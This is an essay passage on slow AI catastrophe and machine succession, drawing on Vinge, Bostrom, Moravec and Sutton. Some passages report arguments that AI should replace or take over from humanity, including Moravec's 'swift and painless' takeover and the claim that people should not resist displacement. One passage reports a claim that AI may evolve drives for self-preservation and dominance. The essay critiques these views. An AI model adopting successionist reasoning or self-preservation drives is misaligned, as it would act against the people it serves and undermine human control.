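Governments have already handed decisions to much simpler software. From 2016 Australia used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people on welfare. It spread their yearly income evenly across two-week periods, which produced false debts for people whose earnings varied, and it sent out demands with little human checking. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to refund about A$720 million. Victims, lawyers and journalists outside the department that ran the scheme forced this correction, which took more than three years even though the error was easy to explain.

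### Accumulating harms and public resistance

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises a different account of slow catastrophe, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In this account, AI causes many moderate harms that together weaken society: manipulation, threats to security, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived sets off an irreversible collapse.

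If Kasirzadeh is right, people should see more fraud, more dangerous cyberattacks and weaker institutions well before the collapse. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, however, crime could fall, public services could improve and the economy could boom while people lost control of all three. People might be more likely to resist the future Kasirzadeh describes, because it would harm them sooner.

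Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both accounts underestimate resistance. He objects that they include feedback that makes things worse, as when companies use their profits to weaken the rules that limit those profits, but leave out feedback that slows the process, as when people who lose their jobs organise against the cause. In his view, the accounts therefore portray people as passively watching their society slide towards disaster.

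Jedlička expects AI to divide people between those who depend on it for their living or become attached to it and those who resent losing work or freedom. Their reactions will depend as much on what they believe about AI as on what it does. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over could also change the outcome, by leading people to restrict AI and so prevent the takeover. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect the technological singularity.

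His criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they propose laws, taxes and cultural norms that would slow the process. But they say little about strikes, mass movements or civil conflict, which have accompanied many earlier technological changes.

People may also become less able to resist as the need to resist grows. Suppose their anger grows with the share of work that machines have taken, while their bargaining power shrinks. If that share is d, the pressure they can apply is roughly d × (1 − d). It peaks when machines do half the work, and at 90% it is no stronger than at 10%. This rough model leaves out voting, which does not depend on having a job, but it suggests that strikes would work best while employers still needed many of the strikers.

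The historical cases fit this fairly well. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios could not yet replace the writers. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, but the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and the machines continued to spread. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s did better. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians whose book Jedlička cites, concluded that those machines did not return on the old scale.

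Resistance to AI has included hunger strikes, union bargaining and attempts to sabotage training data. Jedlička concedes the protests are not large enough to stop AI from spreading, but he thinks they may grow, partly because many of the workers at risk are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. The AI company employees who asked in July 2026 for tools to slow development were also responding to what they expected to happen. Their request fits his idea of a social singularity, but it has not yet changed the industry's course enough to count as one.

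Conflict might not slow the loss of influence. Governments that feared an uprising might automate their police sooner, and countries at war would have more reason to let machines make quick decisions. Jedlička describes how the atomic bomb led governments to spend far more on military science. He also accepts that society might spend years on the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe before a revolt interrupted it, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power.

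## Minds that replace humans or serve as parts of larger systems

A society that no longer needed people might still use minds about as capable as human ones. Vinge was thinking of such minds in 1993 when he wrote that extinction "may not be the scariest possibility".

### Minds as components

Some of the component minds on Vinge's list would run autonomous devices, and others would be "self-aware daemons" inside larger minds. In computing, a daemon is a program that runs in the background, such as one that queues documents for a printer. Vinge also drew on the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind is a society of simpler agents, and he thought some of the agents in a strongly superhuman mind would be very competent.

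In Vinge's scenario, the parts of a larger system would be conscious, unlike the parts of a human brain that process vision without our noticing, which presumably are not. One such mind might process signals for its whole existence, and another might resemble a person with a single obsession. They might not suffer, since their designers could make them enjoy the work, as Moravec planned for his robots. People who think a contented slave is still wronged would consider this no better.

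Vinge asked readers to consider the different ways people treat animals. People keep some as pets, experiment on others, and slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Superhuman minds would presumably not want to eat people, which may be why Vinge found the cruder abuses implausible. His component minds are probably most like working dogs, because breeders shaped what those dogs want to fit the job, to the point that a border collie without sheep may try to herd children.

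Vinge himself later questioned the comparison with animals. In a 1996 essay he attached to his replies to Hanson's symposium, he wrote that people who reason from the treatment of animals "have much to fear", but he proposed bacteria and business corporations as better models. Very different types of bacteria swap genes, so a solution that loses in one place can survive in another. When a company fails, its staff take what they know to other companies. He imagined superhuman minds that join to work on a hard problem and then break into "smaller souls (perhaps of merely human size)".

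These smaller souls might do much the same work as the components in the 1993 essay, but they could rejoin the larger mind and share what it knew, whereas a component might be stuck in its job permanently. Good (1962) had already observed in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or ...". He also thought that machines might feel pleasure and pain. If they did, it would matter a good deal to the parts whether they counted as separate machines.

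### The Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge found some hope in Good's Meta-Golden Rule, that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He called it a "wonderful, paradoxical idea" but wrote that most of his friends did not believe it because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate".

Following the golden rule is often in a person's interest because equals can return a favour or an injury. A mouse can do neither to a person, so any reward for being kind to it must come from someone else. Suppose a mind thinks it may meet a superior that will treat it as it treated its own inferiors. If it would lose 1 unit of value by being kind and 1,000 units to a cruel superior, kindness is in its interest as long as the chance of such a meeting is above one in a thousand.

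The superior mind also needs a reason to follow the rule, perhaps fear of a still greater mind. The most powerful mind has nobody to fear, so it lacks this reason unless it can never be sure that it is the most powerful. Even then, it would have to guess that its superiors reward kindness and not, say, efficiency. Following the rule might therefore benefit a mind, but one that was not already inclined to be kind could easily find reasons not to follow it.

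Vinge added that if people could follow the rule, that might indicate how plausible such kindness is "in this universe". The evidence so far is mixed, because people have mostly been kind to animals when it required little sacrifice. When the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, for example, most of its members already had little use for whale products. A superintelligence might likewise spare humanity if doing so required little sacrifice, but treating its own components kindly could reduce their output.

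### Competition without anyone to benefit

The component minds in Vinge's essay are at least awake. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how competition might produce a world where nobody is. He was arguing against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution has led to ever more complex and conscious creatures and will therefore keep going in a good direction. His first scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", runs as follows:

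1. Some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves.
2. Researchers learn to separate a mind's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and so earn more.
3. Uploads start to buy abilities instead of keeping their own. They begin with arithmetic, go on to language, and end by hiring "executive-modules" to run their personal lives.
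4. Uploads who still do everything themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, and they lose ground.
5. Eventually the economy consists of modules and huge complexes of modules, and perhaps none of them is conscious.

Bostrom called the result an "uninhabited society", which could be richer and more intricate than anything today but would have nobody in it to benefit. He objected to replacing humans with machines that could not benefit themselves, not to replacing biological humans with machines as such, because he saw no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon.

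In his second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious but give up humour, love, games, art and everything else people enjoy for its own sake. They spend their lives on repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". They resemble Vinge's single-minded components and the copied workers whose wages Hanson expected to fall to the minimum.

A small advantage in copying speed would be enough for one group of uploads to far outnumber another. Bostrom thought a population of uploads might double in days. Suppose half of them keep their hobbies and double every ten days, while the other half do nothing but work and double every nine. If both groups have room to keep copying, the workers will outnumber the hobbyists by about 17 to 1 after a year.

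Moravec had described a similar process at the symposium where Vinge presented his essay. His *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1993) compares an uploaded human trying to earn a living among AIs to someone in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. Moravec guessed that storing a simulated body and its surroundings would take a thousand times as much memory as storing the mind, so the upload would discard the body first. It would then replace its mental processes, one by one, with better programs bought from the AIs. Moravec wrote that what remained "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

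Moravec thought this bodiless mind might be wonderful in its clarity and breadth of understanding, while Bostrom feared that a very similar process might leave no mind at all. They differed partly because Moravec counted so many things as conscious. He wrote that even a chess program has a consciousness, which is "pure chess". On that view, a busy economy would rarely lack consciousness.

### What the scenario assumes

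Bostrom did not predict either outcome. He wanted to show that nobody has good grounds for confidence in the opposite. The first scenario needs several things to be true:

- **Minds come apart.** Engineers must be able to copy a mind and split it into modules that work with a stranger's modules. Bostrom conceded that a mathematics module might need a language module made to fit it, and that the most efficient bundle might turn out to be roughly a human mind.
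- **Consciousness does not pay.** If the best way to do hard work happens to involve experience, competition will preserve it. Nobody knows whether it does.
- **Selection is free to work.** Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, respond to a related claim by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. At present, though, people decide which models to copy, much as breeders decide which dogs to breed. Bostrom's process needs that decision to pass to the minds themselves or to an unregulated market.

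At the 1993 symposium, participants asked Moravec whether practically immortal minds would keep a Darwinian urge to compete. Most might not, but Bostrom's argument requires only a few that do, because those few would multiply. Bostrom thought some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves.

He also explained why the past is a poor guide. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, but few men do, because human desires evolved for different conditions. Average incomes have risen only because economies have grown faster than populations. Minds that could copy themselves in days would make the population grow faster than the economy, pushing incomes back towards subsistence.

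Bostrom doubted the hopeful reply that play and art would survive because they are useful as signals. Dancing or telling jokes may advertise a person's qualities, much as a peacock's tail shows fitness because only a fit peacock can spare the energy to grow one. But many such displays evolved to attract mates, and uploads reproduce by copying. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would also use fewer resources than a display, just as lenders today prefer bank statements to expensive watches. And some wasteful displays, such as gang violence, are not worth saving.

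### Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom considered two responses. People could try to stop the wrong kinds of mind from arising, but minds change as they learn and combine, and preventing every bad change might require a society in which nobody could experiment. People could also change the economic incentives. He preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of mind worth having, because a ban would also forbid the most productive uses. In the example above, a tax that slowed the workers' copying to once every ten days would keep the two groups equal.

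He gave three reasons why people who cared about the hobbyists could not simply pay to support them. The workers might grow powerful enough to rob them, by force or by influencing laws. The hobbyists' values might drift. And if a million people want such minds to exist in the distant future, each can leave the expense to the others.

The tax would have to apply everywhere. If one country slowed its workers to ten days and its neighbour left them at nine, the neighbour would pull ahead, and the countries would be competing again. Bostrom therefore concluded that only a singleton, with no rivals to outcompete it, could control evolution. He said it could be a world government, a world dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced. As a dictatorship, it could closely resemble other disasters on Vinge's list.

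The tax would also be hard to administer. Officials would have to know which minds were conscious in order to subsidise them, and unconscious minds would have a strong incentive to pass as conscious.

### The case for machine successors

Moravec did not think replacement by machines would be a loss. "The robots will be a continuation of us," he told Platt in 1995, and they would no more make humanity extinct than a new generation of children makes its parents extinct. He also wondered who really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera". Sooner or later, he argued, biological people will face an asteroid, a change in the Sun or an incurable disease that they cannot survive, so humanity may have to choose between heirs of a different kind and no heirs.

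Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is the best-known defender of succession today. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or to AI-enhanced people is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

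Sutton sees this as the latest of four stages of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. People already make intelligent beings by having children, but without understanding how intelligence works. Designed minds could understand and improve themselves. He says it is "our choice" whether to regard them as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear. He adds that most people have never had much control over the world, that humanity's record is not very good, and that insisting on running the future because "we are here first" is a kind of entitlement. His February 2026 talk *The future of AI* urges people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

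Few people think AI should replace humanity. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a symposium in New York on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. When Brad Carson, a former congressman, said there that he wanted AI to remain a tool, the organiser, Dan Faggella, told him that most people in the room disagreed.

A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Alignment and succession* makes the argument that seems hardest to answer. The commenter feels no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of machines, and does not expect those humans' values to be any closer to the commenter's own than the machines' values would be. Someone in the Stone Age might have felt the same about us. If the machines were conscious, lived well, and inherited human science and music, and if nobody had died to make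 room for them, opponents of replacement would have to explain why biological descent matters so much.

### The case against

Drexler had answered one version of the argument in *Engines of Creation*. He wrote that self-copying machines that destroyed all life might be superior in an evolutionary sense, but that this would not make them valuable, and they might be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass. Bostrom made the same point with the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but that would not make their victory good.

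Sutton does not claim that winning proves merit, so this does not refute him. But his four reasons support only the conclusion that succession will happen. In 1998 Vinge warned that it is persuasive to argue that something is both good and inevitable. He wrote that many successful ideologies have made both claims, which are sometimes true. Sutton makes both too. According to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge*, he said that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good". He was more careful with Patel, conceding that succession could also turn out badly.

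Patel accepted all four of Sutton's reasons but did not share his attitude. He said that calling the successors part of humanity settles little, because the Nazis were human too. He added that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was being proposed. He also compared AI to children whose parents do not plan their careers but try to give them good values. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but he agreed that change should be voluntary.

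One company could build a successor that displaced billions of people who never agreed to it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Sutton as saying that such machines might "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. When Platt asked Moravec about people who did not want this future, Moravec replied that they would get used to it. He expected the eventual takeover to be "swift and painless". Killing people, even painlessly, would make these machines unlike children who inherit from their parents.

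*Alignment and succession* separates two meanings of "successionism", the claim that AI should steer the future and the claim that a world in which only AIs have experiences could be at least as good as one with people in it. It argues against both with a story in which a visitor to a forest lists what she likes about the trees, and a salesman offers her plastic ones with more of everything on the list. She would be foolish to accept, because her list never captured everything she valued. Readers replied that someone could improve a real forest, for example by bringing back the giant chestnuts that disease wiped out. Both points about forests are right. The story works against anyone who wants to maximise a short definition of value, such as intelligence or complexity, but not against someone who has met a particular machine and judges it a better heir.

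The essay also defends a right to protect your own kind without having to prove it is the best. A commenter pointed out that AIs could claim the same right.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by Kulveit, attributes the appeal of these ideas partly to emotion. People who build AI know the arguments that it may be dangerous but want to see themselves as good, and believing that machines deserve to replace humans would ease that tension. This may well explain why the idea spreads in AI companies, but it isn't evidence that the idea is false, since people can also take comfort in true beliefs.

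### Vinge's immortal mind

Vinge argued that an immortal mind has to keep growing to avoid repeating itself. If he was right, even people who want no successors might end up with them. If a mind doubled in size every thousand years, the original person would make up less than a millionth of it after 20,000 years.

Vinge thought the being a mind grew into would still be everything the original was, "but so much vastly more". He compared this growth to the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that biological life began as an adjunct to growing crystals and later did without them. The comparison is less comforting than he may have intended, because the later life kept nothing recognisable of the crystals. In 1998 he wrote that he could imagine living ten thousand years, but that to live a billion he would have to become "something much, much greater", and that he did not object to this.

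This happens to a lesser degree in ordinary lives. An adult of eighty has few of the memories, opinions or tastes she had at four, yet nobody says that the child died. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is a chain of psychological connections, which can vary in strength. On that view, Vinge's immortal would slowly fade out as the connections to the original weakened, without any moment of death.

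The immortal might therefore end up as unlike a human as one of Moravec's robots, or as an upload that sold off its mind piece by piece. But the immortal has at least chosen each step and looked forward to the next, whereas the upload had to change or go broke. A person whom the robots displaced had no say, and no later stage of that person exists. All three cases are replacements if the end result is what matters, but if consent and continuity matter, only the upload's change and the person's displacement are clearly bad.

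### Whose loss counts

Whether any of these outcomes is a catastrophe depends on what a person values. The table compares three standards. "Good machines" means conscious machines whose lives go well.

| Outcome | The human species | People alive now | Conscious minds of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good machines kill everyone | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Terrible, but later lives might outweigh it |
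| People stop having children and leave the world to good machines | Catastrophe | Acceptable if they agree | Acceptable, perhaps an improvement |
| People do the same, but the machines are not conscious | Catastrophe | Acceptable if they agree | Catastrophe |
| People grow into something unrecognisable | Probably a catastrophe | Depends on whether they survive the change | Acceptable |
| People prosper while vast numbers of component minds suffer | Acceptable | Acceptable | Catastrophe |

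Most people hold some mixture of the three standards. Someone who cares only about the species would overlook Vinge's components, while counting only conscious minds could lead someone to excuse a massacre. Bostrom and Moravec both mostly use the third standard, so their disagreement is about what machines experience.

The third standard cannot be applied without knowing whether AI systems have moral status, which is in dispute in 2026. Today's models learned from human writing, so they can describe feelings fluently whether or not they have any. Another commenter on *Alignment and succession* asks what would happen if keeping humans in control caused an enormous amount of suffering among AIs. If AIs can suffer, waiting to hand over control does real harm, and the harm grows with the number of machines. But people who kept control could still free the machines or treat them better once they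 knew more, whereas if they handed the world to machines that felt nothing, nobody would be left to notice the mistake.
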